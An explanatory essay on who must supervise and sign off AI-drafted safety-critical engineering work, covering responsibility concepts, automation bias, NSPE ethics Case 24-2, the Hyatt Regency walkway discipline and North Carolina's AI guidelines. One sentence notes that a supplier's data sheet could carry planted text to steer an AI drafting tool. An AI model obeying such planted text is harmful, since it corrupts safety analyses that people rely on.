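# Who holds supervisory responsibility for AI-assisted safety-critical engineering work

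## What supervising engineering work means, and why a reliable tool does not replace it

AI-assisted engineering is engineering work that an AI system has partly produced, such as a structural calculation, a piece of control software or a safety document for a regulator. Such work is safety-critical when an error in it can lead to death, injury or serious damage. Engineering professions and regulators had rules about who must direct, check and approve safety-critical work long before language models existed, and they must now apply those rules to drafts that no person wrote. Applying any of these rules raises the questions of who has the authority and duty to supervise the work and how reliable the AI system is. Evidence that the system is reliable does not settle who must supervise the work, though the two questions are easily confused.

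Suppose a firm is designing a small chemical plant, and one of its engineers asks a language model to draft the hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the plant could cause harm. The model returns a table of forty hazards, each with a cause, a consequence and a safeguard. The engineer reads the table, corrects a few valve numbers and signs it. The table omits the risk of reverse flow, in which one of the pumps stops and the reactor's contents run back into a feed tank and react there. Because the hazard isn't listed, nobody designs a safeguard against it. A year after start-up, the pump stops and the tank bursts.

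### Work, authority, accountability and liability

"Who was responsible?" has at least four answers here, because "responsible" can mean that someone did the work, had authority over it, had to account for it, or was legally liable for it.

The model did most of the work and the engineer did a little. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the senses of "responsible" along lines that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart drew, starting with causation. It counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The model's omission passes that test, as does the engineer's signature and perhaps the decision of a manager who allowed one afternoon for the review. Being a cause therefore does little to settle who is responsible, and it does least in the model's case. According to the paper, a model can have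 tasks but no duties, because no legal system treats an AI system as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise.

Supervisory authority is the recognised power to direct, change, reject and approve the work. The signature suggests that the engineer had this power. Suppose, though, that the firm had already ordered the pipework and that the project manager would have overruled any objection. The engineer then had a pen and very little authority. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call choices of this sort "pseudo-options" and deny that they amount to oversight. Their paper concerns people who watch over AI systems in operation, but its four conditions carry over well to a person reviewing a draft:

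- Causal power: the engineer can send the analysis back, and construction waits.
- Epistemic access: the engineer knows enough about the chemistry, and about how the draft came into being, to see what might be wrong with it.
- Self-control: the engineer has the time and the attention to do the review properly.
- Fitting intentions: the engineer wants to find faults more than to meet Friday's deadline.

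Lacking a meaningful choice also seems to change how people see their own role. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than participants who had one. Someone who cannot refuse to sign off on work may well stop checking it closely.

Accountability is the duty to answer for the work afterwards to a client, a regulator, a licensing board or a court, even if no accident occurs. If an operator had noticed the reverse-flow path before start-up, the omission would have hurt no one, but a licensing board could still have asked the engineer why they had signed an incomplete analysis.

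Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to having to pay compensation. In common-law countries, people usually seek compensation through a negligence claim, which Porter and colleagues say requires four things: a duty of care to the claimant, a breach of that duty, harm caused by the breach, and harm of a kind that falls within the duty. Without harm, the claim fails, however careless the review was. An employer is often liable for an employee's negligence, so someone who never saw the analysis can also be liable.

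These four can fall on different people, and the person nearest the accident tends to fare badly. Porter and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a human operator who absorbs the legal blame for failures that began far upstream. Their example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, they write, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. An engineer who signs AI-drafted work faces much the same risk. Porter and colleagues would ask whether the firm stated the reviewing role clearly, whether the role fitted the context, whether anyone could have carried it out with the support available, and whether it clashed with the engineer's other tasks. One afternoon to review forty hazards, with a delivery date to meet, probably fails the last two tests. Some rules try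 to keep signature and authority with the same person. The North American licensing rule of responsible charge, for instance, lets engineers seal only work that they have directly controlled and personally supervised.

### Three places where AI enters safety work

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems and software working correctly when needed. A safety function is a specific action they must perform, such as closing a valve when the pressure passes a limit. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, covers three uses of AI in this field.

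AI can be part of a safety function, as when a neural network monitors a camera feed and stops a press when it detects a hand. AI can also run equipment that conventional safety functions guard. For example, a learned controller might adjust a furnace while an ordinary relay cuts the fuel if the furnace gets too hot. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an AI system helps operators understand a leak while an independent emergency shutdown system, built on conventional logic, provides the protection. Engineers can also use AI to design and develop safety functions, for example by having a language model write the logic for a valve, in which case the running plant may contain no AI.

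The subject here is AI used for design and development. This includes hazard analysis, which comes before the code and determines which safety functions get built. A relay can still block a bad command from an AI furnace controller, but a hazard missing from the analysis will have no safeguard against it, because the safeguards are based on the analysis.

The technical report's ranking of risks may understate this. It combines classes of AI technology with "usage levels". KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a German commentary on the draft, notes that the scheme treated AI within a safety function as highly critical and AI used to develop one as less critical. The commentary objects that the levels ignore the actual risk from the system as a whole. That objection looks right for the chemical plant, where a drafting error leaves a tank with no protection. Nobody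 has to follow the ranking, because TR 5469 is guidance, as the certifier Nemko points out. The technical specification due to follow it, TS 22440, is still in preparation, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of its third part in April 2026. TR 5469 also notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it.

### Robustness belongs to the tool, supervision to a person and a piece of work

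Technical robustness is how reliably a system performs as intended, including under errors, unusual inputs and attack. A 2010 definition from the standards bodies, reproduced in SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, describes functioning correctly "in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". For AI systems, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes two causes of failure. Inputs can drift away from the training data unintentionally, as when a hospital's new X-ray machine produces images that look different, or someone can alter an input deliberately to change the output. The Act's articles treat deliberate attacks as a cybersecurity matter and use "robustness" only for unintended causes. The wider sense is more useful for a drafting tool, which is exposed to both. A model that does well on refineries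 may do worse on battery stores, and a supplier's data sheet could contain text planted to steer the draft.

Engineers test a tool's robustness by giving it a few hundred plant descriptions whose hazards they already know and counting the hazards it misses. They then repeat the test with unusual or corrupted inputs. The results show how the tool performs under those conditions and do not depend on who later uses it.

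Testing a tool's robustness does not show whether anyone supervised the work. Two engineers might receive the same draft from the same tool. One has the power to reject it, knows the process, spends three days on it and records what she checked and changed. The other signs it and forwards it. The tool is equally robust in both cases, but only the first engineer supervised the work. Supervision is a relation between a person and a piece of work, and the evidence for it is in appointment letters, qualifications, timesheets and review records. According to *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI similarly treats responsibility as relational "rather than an agent or system property". The EU AI Act's *Recital 27* likewise lists human oversight and technical robustness as separate principles.

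A tool's test results affect how much checking a supervisor has to do. Several industries use a procedure called tool qualification, which sets the evidence required before engineers may rely on a tool's output without fully checking it. Qualification does not determine who approves the finished analysis.

### When a better tool leaves more hazards behind

A reliable tool does not by itself remove the need for supervision, as the calculation in the table illustrates. The figures are all invented and assume a large plant, or a series of plants, with 1,000 real hazards.

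| | First tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards the tool misses | 50 (5%) | 30 (3%) |
| Misses the reviewer catches | 30 (60% of 50) | 3 (10% of 30) |
| Hazards still missing at signature | 20 (2%) | 27 (2.7%) |

The better tool makes two-fifths fewer errors, but the signed analysis gets worse because the reviewer has come to trust the tool and has stopped searching. If *m* is the share of hazards that the tool misses and *c* is the share of those misses that the reviewer catches, then *m*(1 − *c*) is the share that both miss. Under the first arrangement, that share was 2%. With *m* at 3%, the reviewer has to catch more than a third of the tool's misses to improve on that. But a tool that missed fewer than 2% of hazards would be an improvement even if the reviewer caught nothing.

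The benefit of a more reliable tool depends on whether *c* stays constant when *m* falls. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues for AI as a second pair of eyes in laboratory safety and in effect assumes that it does. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI system spots 60%, the chance that both miss one is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. If the AI system spots 70%, that chance falls to 6%. The multiplication is valid only if the two sets of errors are independent. Radpour acknowledges this, and describes the most dangerous situation as the one in which people defer to wrong outputs and the errors become correlated. The improvement from 8% to 6% would also disappear if the better AI system led the researcher to spot only slightly fewer hazards, 73% instead of 80%.

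There is some evidence that people do slacken in this way. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), models a person who can either make an effort and get the answer right or save the effort and follow the machine. Such a person works only when the machine's signal leaves real doubt. A more precise machine leaves doubt less often, so more of its remaining errors pass unexamined. Joint accuracy is therefore U-shaped. It is perfect with a useless machine, because the person does everything, and with a flawless one, but lower in between. Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each and told them how good their AI assistance was. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, those whose AI was right about 75% of the time outperformed those whose AI was right about 85% of the time. The more experienced recruiters drove the effect. Recruiters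 are not engineers with a licence to lose, so the size of the effect may not transfer. The tendency to accept a machine's output and search less for what it missed is called automation bias.

Skill can fade as well as attention. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who learn from the cases where the AI system fails and they do the work themselves, and who lose skill on the cases they leave to it. If π is the system's failure rate, φ the rate of learning and γ the rate of forgetting, the share of cases people must do themselves to stay competent is γ/(φπ + γ), which approaches 100% as failures become rare. This result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. *The Institutional Window* also considers a version in which carefully checking correct output builds some skill. If checking built as much skill as doing the work, π would drop out of the formula,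 and greater reliability would no longer raise the required share. How much skill a reviewer of hazard analyses keeps may therefore depend largely on whether they reconstruct the reasoning or skim the table.

So a firm cannot set its requirements for the tool and for the reviewer separately, since changing one changes the other. But nobody can tell from the 2% or the 2.7% who could have refused the analysis. Even if only one hazard in ten thousand remained, the project manager who overrules every objection would still be in charge of the pipework.

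### Who can hold the power to refuse

Porter and colleagues allow that both individuals and institutions can bear legal duties, and industry rules assign duties to both. North American licensing boards hold an individual licensed engineer responsible. Standards for cars, industrial equipment and railways describe project roles, such as safety manager, and leave companies to fill them. Aviation authorities approve whole organisations to do design work. Nuclear regulators hold the licence holder responsible, usually the company that runs the plant, even if a contractor or language model wrote the document. The EU's AI Act gives duties to both the provider and the user of a regulated AI system.

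One project can fall under several of these arrangements at once, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for what. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) maps the responsibilities around a safety-critical system as a network to find duties that nobody holds, that two parties both hold, or that nobody has communicated to their holder. The chemical plant could easily have such a gap. The engineer sees that the firm has approved the language model and assumes somebody has tested whether it misses hazards. The people who approved it skipped that test because they were relying on the engineer's review.

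## A licensed engineer seals AI-drafted plans: the 2024 ethics ruling

In the United States, state boards license individual engineers and can revoke their licences. A licensed engineer seals finished work with a stamp and signature, certifying that the engineer had responsible charge of it. Before sealing work that an AI tool drafted, the engineer needs to know what responsible charge requires.

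The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is a membership body whose Board of Ethical Review applies the society's code of ethics to particular situations. Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an engineer who used AI to draft a report and a set of plans. The case has a 2024 number, but NSPE (2025) did not announce it to members until September 2025. It is best treated as hypothetical, because its characters have letters for names and NSPE states in a standing note that the board considers both real and hypothetical matters. The board's opinions are guidance, and it cannot revoke a licence.

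### A report and a set of plans

Engineer A is an environmental engineer with several years' experience who is technically strong but less confident as a writer. Client W hires A for two jobs at a site A has observed for more than a year. A is to write a report on an organic compound that has become a contaminant of concern, including an analysis of the site's groundwater data, and to prepare plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure. Engineer B, A's mentor and supervisor, used to review A's drafts but has recently retired. A turns to AI software that is new to the market and A has never used.

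For the report, A enters the client's information, refines the prompts a few times and gets a draft. A then checks the key facts against journal articles, searches for phrases online to make sure the text isn't copied, and rewords some of it. A labels the report a draft but seals it anyway, and doesn't mention AI. The client is satisfied, though the report reads as if two people had written it. The introduction about the compound is exceptionally polished, while the groundwater section needs small grammar edits.

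For the plans, A enters the client's information again, and the drafting tool produces layouts and technical specifications. A gives them what the case calls a "cursory review" and adjusts a few elements to suit the site. Client W finds that dimensions are misaligned and that key safety features required by local regulations are missing, and tells A to revise the plans.

### What the ethics board decided

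The board called A's use of AI for the report "partly ethical, and partly unethical". A was competent in the subject and had not misrepresented their qualifications. Under the code, engineers may sign only documents prepared under their "direction and control", and the board thought that A's thorough review met this condition. But A had put the client's private information into an open-source AI interface without permission, which the board considered equivalent to placing it in the public domain. The report also lacked citations to technical authorities. On confidentiality, the board seems to have assumed that A used a public website. Open-source software can also run on an engineer's own computer, without the information leaving the office.

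The board found that A misused AI by sealing the plans and sending them to the client without having kept responsible charge of the tool and its output, though it did not object to AI-assisted drafting itself. In its conclusion, the board assumed that A had sealed the plans, although the stated facts include a seal only on the report. According to the board, AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work, and A's failure to notice the errors was a further sign of too little diligence. Because licensing law requires responsible charge, A had also broken the code's rule on complying with that law. The errors could have endangered the public, whose safety the code puts first.

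Third, the board concluded that A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it, though the board encouraged engineers to consider doing so.

The finding on the plans relies on NSPE's position statement *Responsible Charge* (2017), which the society revised in 2019. The statement adds requirements to "direct control and personal supervision", a phrase from the model law of the licensing boards' national council. The engineer must be "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion", and must make engineering decisions personally or direct and control others who make them. An engineer who merely reviews finished drawings or documents, "without involvement in the design and development process", is not in responsible charge.

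NSPE's board compared the software to an engineering intern to explain what A should have done. An engineer who gives an intern a problem sets guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenges the intern's recommendations, and makes sure to understand the result. The engineer accepts the work only once it meets both personal and professional standards. The comparison correctly places authority with the engineer, who is in charge however often the intern makes mistakes.

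The comparison with an intern is less helpful on how to check the work. A supervisor can ask an intern why a safety feature is missing and learn from the answer what the intern has misunderstood. A language model will also produce an explanation, but it may have little to do with how the model produced the drawing. The supervisor also usually knows what the intern has done before and can check the unfamiliar parts more closely. Engineer A had no such history with the software. The board said that AI cannot replicate critical discussion, mentorship and professional development, all of which Engineer B had provided. When B retired, A lost a reviewer but got help with drafting instead of review.

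The board also drew on two older cases about software. In Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, it considered whether engineers could seal plans produced with computer-aided drafting and design, and decided that they could as long as they had checked and reviewed the plans "in some detail". It also in effect described automation bias, warning that an engineer with confidence in the system might be tempted to adopt a solution that the engineer "has neither prepared nor fully understands".

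In NSPE's Case 98-3, *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design*, a chemical engineer with no construction experience orders a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking, then starts offering construction design. The board found this unethical because a CD-ROM cannot supply competence that the engineer lacks. The board acknowledged that the case fits Engineer A only loosely. Engineer A knew the field well enough to find the missing safety features but didn't look closely enough.

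### Is it enough to check a finished draft?

The ruling on the report is hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition. The board cited A's review, fact-checking and rewording as evidence that the report had stayed under A's direction and control. But A did all of this after the software had written the draft, and the definition does not accept review after preparation as a substitute for involvement in the work.

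If A's preparation counts as involvement in the design, the plans had nearly as much of it as the report. For the report, A had gathered the material, refined the prompts and observed the site for over a year. A knew the site just as well when producing the plans, and entered the client's information for those too.

A better reply is that the report contained fewer engineering decisions, since summarising how industry makes and uses a compound doesn't involve design choices such as a pipe diameter. The client's remark about two authors also suggests that A may have written much of the groundwater analysis personally. But the board doesn't make this argument, and NSPE's definition covers "documents" as well as drawings.

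NSPE's board probably applied a different test to each document. The code's phrase "direction and control" is fairly easy to satisfy. In another case, the board took "control" to mean "the authority to guide or manage", which A had over a draft on A's own screen. The board had once read the phrase more strictly. In Case 86-2, it ruled that a chief engineer could not seal plans that he had neither prepared nor checked in detail, and its reasoning suggested that he had to do all the preparation himself. Many engineers objected that normal practice would fail this standard, so in Case 90-6 the board required only a check in some detail.

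The position statement is stricter than the older test of a detailed check, as the board recognised in Case 20-02, NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings* (2021). In that case, a public agency had decided how to repair its underground utility lines and hired a consulting firm to draw up the plans. The firm's engineer had reviewed the drawings, but the board said sealing them would be unethical because the engineer had not made or directed the design decisions. Engineer A's report passes the older test, but A's plans fail both. The 2024 ruling therefore does not settle what may become the most common situation, in which an AI tool drafts the plans from start to finish and an engineer then checks them thoroughly.

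The Supreme Court of Missouri considered a similar case in *Bird v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers, Professional Land Surveyors* (2008). An architect had drawn plans for a warehouse but refused to seal them until the builder paid an extra $17,000, so the builder went to an engineer, Bruce Bird. Bird reviewed the plans, did structural and storm-water calculations, revised the roof structure and sealed every page. The state licensing board suspended his licence for three years because he had not supervised the architect.

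The court reversed the decision. Missouri's statute lets engineers seal documents that they have "prepared", and the court held that this did not mean "drafted". It found that Bird had prepared the plans by reviewing them thoroughly and taking responsibility for all of them. But the court still required direct supervision of work by unlicensed people. Software has no licence, so on a strict reading even a thorough review of its output would not be enough. However, the court also accepted that an engineer's plans can contain details copied from standard texts, and an engineer might argue that AI output belongs in that category. The case followed a fee dispute between people, and the court's reasoning could support either view of AI-drafted plans.

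A 2003 Missouri rule, which the court mentions in a footnote, gives some idea of how much work a sufficient review might involve. An engineer who takes over a design from an unavailable colleague must develop a complete design file, including calculations and building code research, and can leave only non-professional work, such as drafting, as it is. An engineer who did this for an AI-drafted plan would have a good claim to responsible charge, but might not save much time.

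Omissions are easier to catch when the engineer is involved before the draft exists. An engineer who first works out which safety features the regulations require can check the AI's plans against that list, instead of having to notice what is missing from finished plans. Engineer A missed required safety features and the engineer at the chemical plant missed the reverse-flow hazard, and a list made in advance would have given both a better chance of catching them.

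### Telling the client about the AI

The ruling is inconsistent about disclosure. The board wrote in its discussion that AI had "fundamentally shaped the report and design documents, warranting disclosure" under section III.9 of the code, but concluded that there was no professional or ethical obligation to disclose.

Section III.9 says that engineers "shall give credit for engineering work to those to whom credit is due". If "those" includes software, disclosure is compulsory and the conclusion is wrong. If it includes only people, the section provides no basis for disclosing AI use, and the discussion was wrong to invoke it. The conclusion treats AI like any other design software, and engineers don't normally credit their spreadsheets. The discussion relies on Case 83-3, which is about acknowledging significant contributions by others. (The magazine version, NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence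 in Engineer Practice* (2025), cites Case 98-3 at this point. That looks like a slip, since the CD-ROM case is about competence.)

The two passages are consistent only if "warranting" means that disclosure would have been a good idea. The board supports this reading elsewhere in the discussion, where it writes that "best practices suggest" informing clients and that doing so could have strengthened trust. On this reading, the reference to section III.9 adds nothing. The conclusion is the board's formal answer, so engineers can reasonably treat disclosure as optional under the code unless their contract requires it.

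The confidentiality finding considerably narrows the engineer's option of not telling the client about AI use, although the board doesn't point this out. Engineer A needed the client's permission before entering private information into the AI tool, and could hardly have asked for it without mentioning the tool. An engineer who sends a client's private data to an outside AI service therefore has to tell the client at least that they are using it. The engineer can still say nothing if the tool runs on the firm's own machines or receives no confidential information.

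The board's answer may also change, because it relied partly on the lack of a universal guideline at the time. NSPE's AI Workgroup is now collecting views from engineering firms, insurers and lawyers on the obligations of licensed engineers who use AI. NSPE has scheduled a web event, *AI and the Licensed Engineer*, for 14 October 2026.

Telling Client W about the AI would not have made W responsible for checking the plans. Engineer A would still have sealed them, and American courts have been strict about what a seal means.

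### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals reviewed the discipline that the state licensing board had imposed on the engineers.

The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the ceiling through both walkways and supported each one directly. Havens Steel, which fabricated the steel parts, ran into problems with this arrangement and proposed two sets of rods, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the ceiling and another to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. The connections on the fourth-floor walkway now had to hold up both walkways,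 which together weighed 142,000 pounds. If the walkways weighed the same and the six connections shared the load equally, the change raised the load on each connection from about 11,800 pounds to about 23,700, not counting the weight of people on the walkways.

The National Bureau of Standards found that the original connections had only 60% of the capacity that the building code required. The connections in the finished hotel had 31%.

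Nobody properly designed the changed connection, so it is hard to say who its designer was. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at the structural engineering firm G.C.E., testified that he had intended Havens to design the connections. But his drawings appeared to show finished connections, and Havens treated them as finished. When Havens proposed the second set of rods, Duncan approved it and assured the architect that it was safe, without doing the necessary calculations. Havens then produced the shop drawings, which show in detail how to make and assemble the parts. When a technician at G.C.E. noticed the change and asked about it, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept".

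Jack Gillum, G.C.E.'s president and Duncan's supervisor, had sealed the structural drawings without reviewing the crucial one or making sure someone else had. He and Duncan also approved Havens's shop drawings. The licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate. The court upheld the revocations, although it threw out one finding of misconduct against Gillum because the complaint had not charged him with it. According to the Wisconsin Department of Regulation & Licensing, Alabama also revoked Gillum's registration, and he surrendered those he held in Colorado and Wisconsin.

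The engineers argued that their profession customarily relied on fabricators to design certain connections. The Missouri Court of Appeals agreed that an engineer could have a fabricator do the design work, but held that the engineer remained responsible for it. Custom could not override the "non-delegable duty" that Missouri's licensing statute gave engineers for projects bearing their seal, so Gillum was responsible for Duncan's failures as well as his own.

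Gillum also testified that he had no authority over Havens's employees and so could not accept responsibility for their drawings. This is a serious objection, because people who are held accountable for work they have no authority over become liability sinks. But the statute made him responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents, and he had attached none. He also had some authority over the shop drawings, since they came to his firm for approval and he could have rejected them.

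The court added that the engineers were subject to discipline "whether or not any collapse subsequently occurred". They had breached their duty by the time their design went into the building with their approval. In Engineer A's case, the client caught the errors while they were still on paper, but the ethics board's finding did not depend on an injury either.

### How far software resembles a fabricator

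Much of the reasoning in *Duncan* carries over to other states and to AI-assisted work, although the case applied one state's statute to a steel company and involved no AI. The court noted that seals create similar responsibilities in other states, citing cases from Oregon, Michigan, Iowa, Georgia and South Dakota. It also found it "inconceivable" that the legislature meant to relieve licensed engineers of responsibility for engineering decisions made by unlicensed people, whom the licensing board could not discipline. A licensing board has even less power over software. An engineer who argues that everyone in the industry now relies on a particular AI tool is making the same argument from custom that Duncan and Gillum made unsuccessfully.

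In some respects an engineer has more control over software than Gillum had over Havens. The engineer can give the tool new constraints, run it again or throw away the draft without renegotiating a contract or offending anybody. The engineer would therefore have difficulty repeating Gillum's complaint that he could not direct the people making the drawings.

Reviewing the output may be harder, though. Havens asked for permission to change the rods, which gave Duncan an obvious reason to do the calculations, as did the technician's question. An AI drafting tool could include an equally dangerous arrangement in a set of plans without identifying it as a change, so the engineer would have to notice that it needed calculations. Havens also employed engineers who could design the connections, whereas Engineer A had no experience from which to judge what the AI tool could do. These differences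 are reasons to check software's work more closely than a fabricator's.

In the Hyatt case, Havens mistakenly thought that Duncan had designed the connections because the drawings looked finished. AI-drafted plans can also look finished when nobody has done the calculations behind them, and a reader may assume that the software checked them against local regulations.

Professional bodies have not suggested that any responsibility passes to the tool. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy that civil engineers must keep responsibility for their projects and that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement (ASCE, 2024). In a separate position statement, NSPE calls for people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. If states adopted this standard, somebody at the software company might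 also have to answer for a bad plan, but the engineer who sealed it would still be responsible.

### The ruling sets no pass mark for the tool

In Case 24-2, NSPE's board looked at what Engineer A had done with each draft and never asked how often the software makes mistakes. It set no error rate below which an engineer may skip the review, and it did not require A to test the tool first. The tool's reliability matters only through what the engineer knows about it. Under Case 90-6, engineers are expected to understand the limitations of their software, and A was using a product for the first time, which was a reason to review the plans slowly.

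The board inferred from the misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in the AI-drafted plans that A's review had been insufficient, and it noted in A's favour that the AI-written report contained no inaccuracies. The inference about the plans is reasonable, since the facts describe the review as cursory and the client noticed the problems without any special investigation. The same kind of inference could mislead in other cases, because careful reviewers sometimes miss errors and a draft can happen to be correct even when the review was careless.

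Even if the tool had produced flawless plans, A's quick look would not have met NSPE's definition, but the client would have had nothing to complain about.

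## Licensing boards turn responsible charge into lists of duties

The ethics ruling on Engineer A left open whether a thorough check of finished AI-drafted plans can count as responsible charge. State licensing boards have to decide real cases, and some have begun to spell out what they expect.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors has given one of the strictest answers. On 16 July 2025 it approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. They apply an existing rule in the state's administrative code, which allows engineers to seal a document only if they were in responsible charge of the work. The guidelines turn that rule into duties for engineers who use AI. Some duties are worded with "shall", which normally marks an obligation, and others with "should", which normally marks a recommendation.

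### The duties in North Carolina

The board uses "shall" for the duty to control data inputs, which makes it mandatory. Engineers may give an AI system only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete, and nobody may change the data without the engineer's knowledge. This is manageable for a set of borehole logs that the engineer uploads, but harder if the tool searches the web while it works and retrieves a supplier's data sheet. The board's opening section requires "complete oversight of all data inputs", so it is safer to treat the data sheet as an input and verify it too. The model's training data can hardly count as an input, because no engineer outside the company that built the model could verify it.

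The board says the supervising engineer "should" be involved while the work is in progress, and "should" use the power to "change, reject or approve" both the unfinished work and the final product. It puts the description of this power in quotation marks, apparently because it comes from existing rules. The description fits supervising a junior colleague who spends three weeks on a design and shows the supervisor a sketch in the first week. An AI tool may produce the whole set of plans in a few minutes, leaving no unfinished work to supervise. An engineer can avoid this by working in stages, for example by approving the loads before asking for a layout and approving the layout before asking for drawings. Engineer A's plans were not produced in stages like these.

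An engineer should also know the project's scope and limitations well enough to answer questions about the engineering decisions. A licensing board can test this fairly easily by asking the engineer why a drainage pipe has a particular diameter, and citing only the software's output would be a poor answer.

The North Carolina board repeats its binding rule that engineers shall work only in areas where they are competent. It adds that they should not use AI on a project for which they lack "established competence through education and experience". The Texas board had published almost the same sentence eight months earlier, but with "or" in place of "and", a difference that may be accidental. Taken literally, the two versions would allow an engineer with the right degree but no practical experience to use AI on such a project in Texas but not in North Carolina.

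The passages on records use both "should" and "shall." Engineers "should" document their calculations, drawings, data inputs and outputs to demonstrate responsible charge. A later section adds assessments of the AI tool and the steps taken to validate its output. Engineers "shall" keep these records in a way that supports their claim to have been in responsible charge. An engineer who supervised carefully but kept no notes would struggle to prove it.

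The board uses "shall" for responsible charge itself and for direct control, but only "should" for being involved in the work, which seems odd because involvement is most of what responsible charge means. Still, an engineer who ignored all the recommendations would have trouble showing responsible charge or direct control. The guidelines include no penalties. To discipline someone, the board would presumably allege a breach of the underlying rule and use the guidelines to show what that rule requires.

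### Reproducing the output without AI

The most demanding requirement is that the engineer "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program", though the engineer doesn't have to reproduce every output.

This works well for a beam calculation. Suppose an AI tool proposes a steel floor beam that spans 6 metres between two supports and carries 20 kilonewtons per metre. (The figures are invented and leave out safety factors.) With *w* as the load per metre and *L* as the span, the greatest bending moment is *wL*²/8, or 90 kilonewton-metres. The beam has a section modulus, a measure of how well its shape resists bending, of 400 cm³. The stress is 225 newtons per square millimetre, below the 275 that a common grade of steel can take.

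The engineer would then work out how far the beam sags, which is 5*wL*⁴/384*EI*. *E* is the stiffness of steel, about 200,000 newtons per square millimetre, and *I* describes the stiffness of the beam's shape, here 6,000 cm⁴. The answer is 28 mm. A common limit for floors is the span divided by 360, which is about 17 mm, so the beam sags too much even though it is strong enough. If the tool had checked only the strength, a reviewer who read through its arithmetic would have found nothing wrong, but an engineer who can do the whole calculation would know that the sag check was missing.

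The duty is much harder to apply to a layout that software has chosen from thousands of options. Suppose a building needs six bracing walls to keep it from swaying, and the architect has left 20 places where they could go. That allows 38,760 layouts. An AI tool picks the one that uses the least concrete while keeping the sway within limits. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each layout would need 6,460 hours, more than three working years, to repeat the search.

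The duty rules out only AI programs, so the engineer could use conventional structural software. At one second per layout, it would check all 38,760 in less than 11 hours. But a bigger building with ten walls and 40 possible places for them has about 848 million layouts, which would take the same software almost 27 years. The guidelines don't define an AI program, so an engineer who used a cleverer search method might have to argue about whether it counted as one.

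An engineer might reply that it is enough to verify the chosen layout independently, without repeating the search. The engineer can calculate the force in each wall for each wind direction, check whether the building twists, and compare the results with the building code. This is a good reply as engineering, because the building's safety depends on these things and not on how anyone found the layout.

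The guidelines only partly support this. In the section on data, the board asks engineers to ensure that results can be "fully understood, replicated, and, if necessary, reproduced". The words "if necessary" suggest that reproduction isn't always needed. But the opening section, which covers "all projects or tasks that involve AI", contains no such qualification. The board also lists reviewing and validating outputs as a separate duty, which it would hardly need to do if validation counted as reproduction. On a plain reading, an engineer who can verify the layout but could not have arrived at it without AI does not meet the guidelines.

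On a more generous reading, "output" means the drawings and calculations for the chosen layout, not the choice itself. An engineer who knew where the walls went could produce those by ordinary methods. This reading fits the purpose of a seal better, because a seal doesn't certify that a design is the cheapest of 38,760. However, it stretches the word "independently", since the wall positions still came from the AI tool. An engineer in North Carolina who wants to rely on this reading should probably ask the board first.

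Even on the generous reading, checking one layout isn't enough if the engineer claims that no other layout is better. If the software had placed fire exits instead of walls, and the engineer's report said that no other arrangement would empty the building faster, the engineer would need evidence about the other arrangements.

### Other bodies ask for verification

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), to which the state boards belong, adopted Position Statement 6.10 on AI in 2025. NCEES writes model laws and licensing exams but doesn't license anyone, so the statement binds nobody until a state adopts it. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to engineers and surveyors with a covering letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). The board wrote that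 the statement was not part of Idaho law or rule, but that more guidance or regulation might follow.

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors issued its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) in response to "numerous inquiries" from engineers and surveyors. The board treated AI as a tool like any other software and concluded that existing law and rules were adequate. The advisory explains how those rules, which bind Texas engineers, apply to AI.

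Canadian provinces also license engineers, and some issue permits to engineering firms. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from the regulator, PEGNL, covers both engineers and firms. Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, has no licensing power. In July 2026 its working group on AI produced the *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, by Cortis, Edman and colleagues, which gives general advice.

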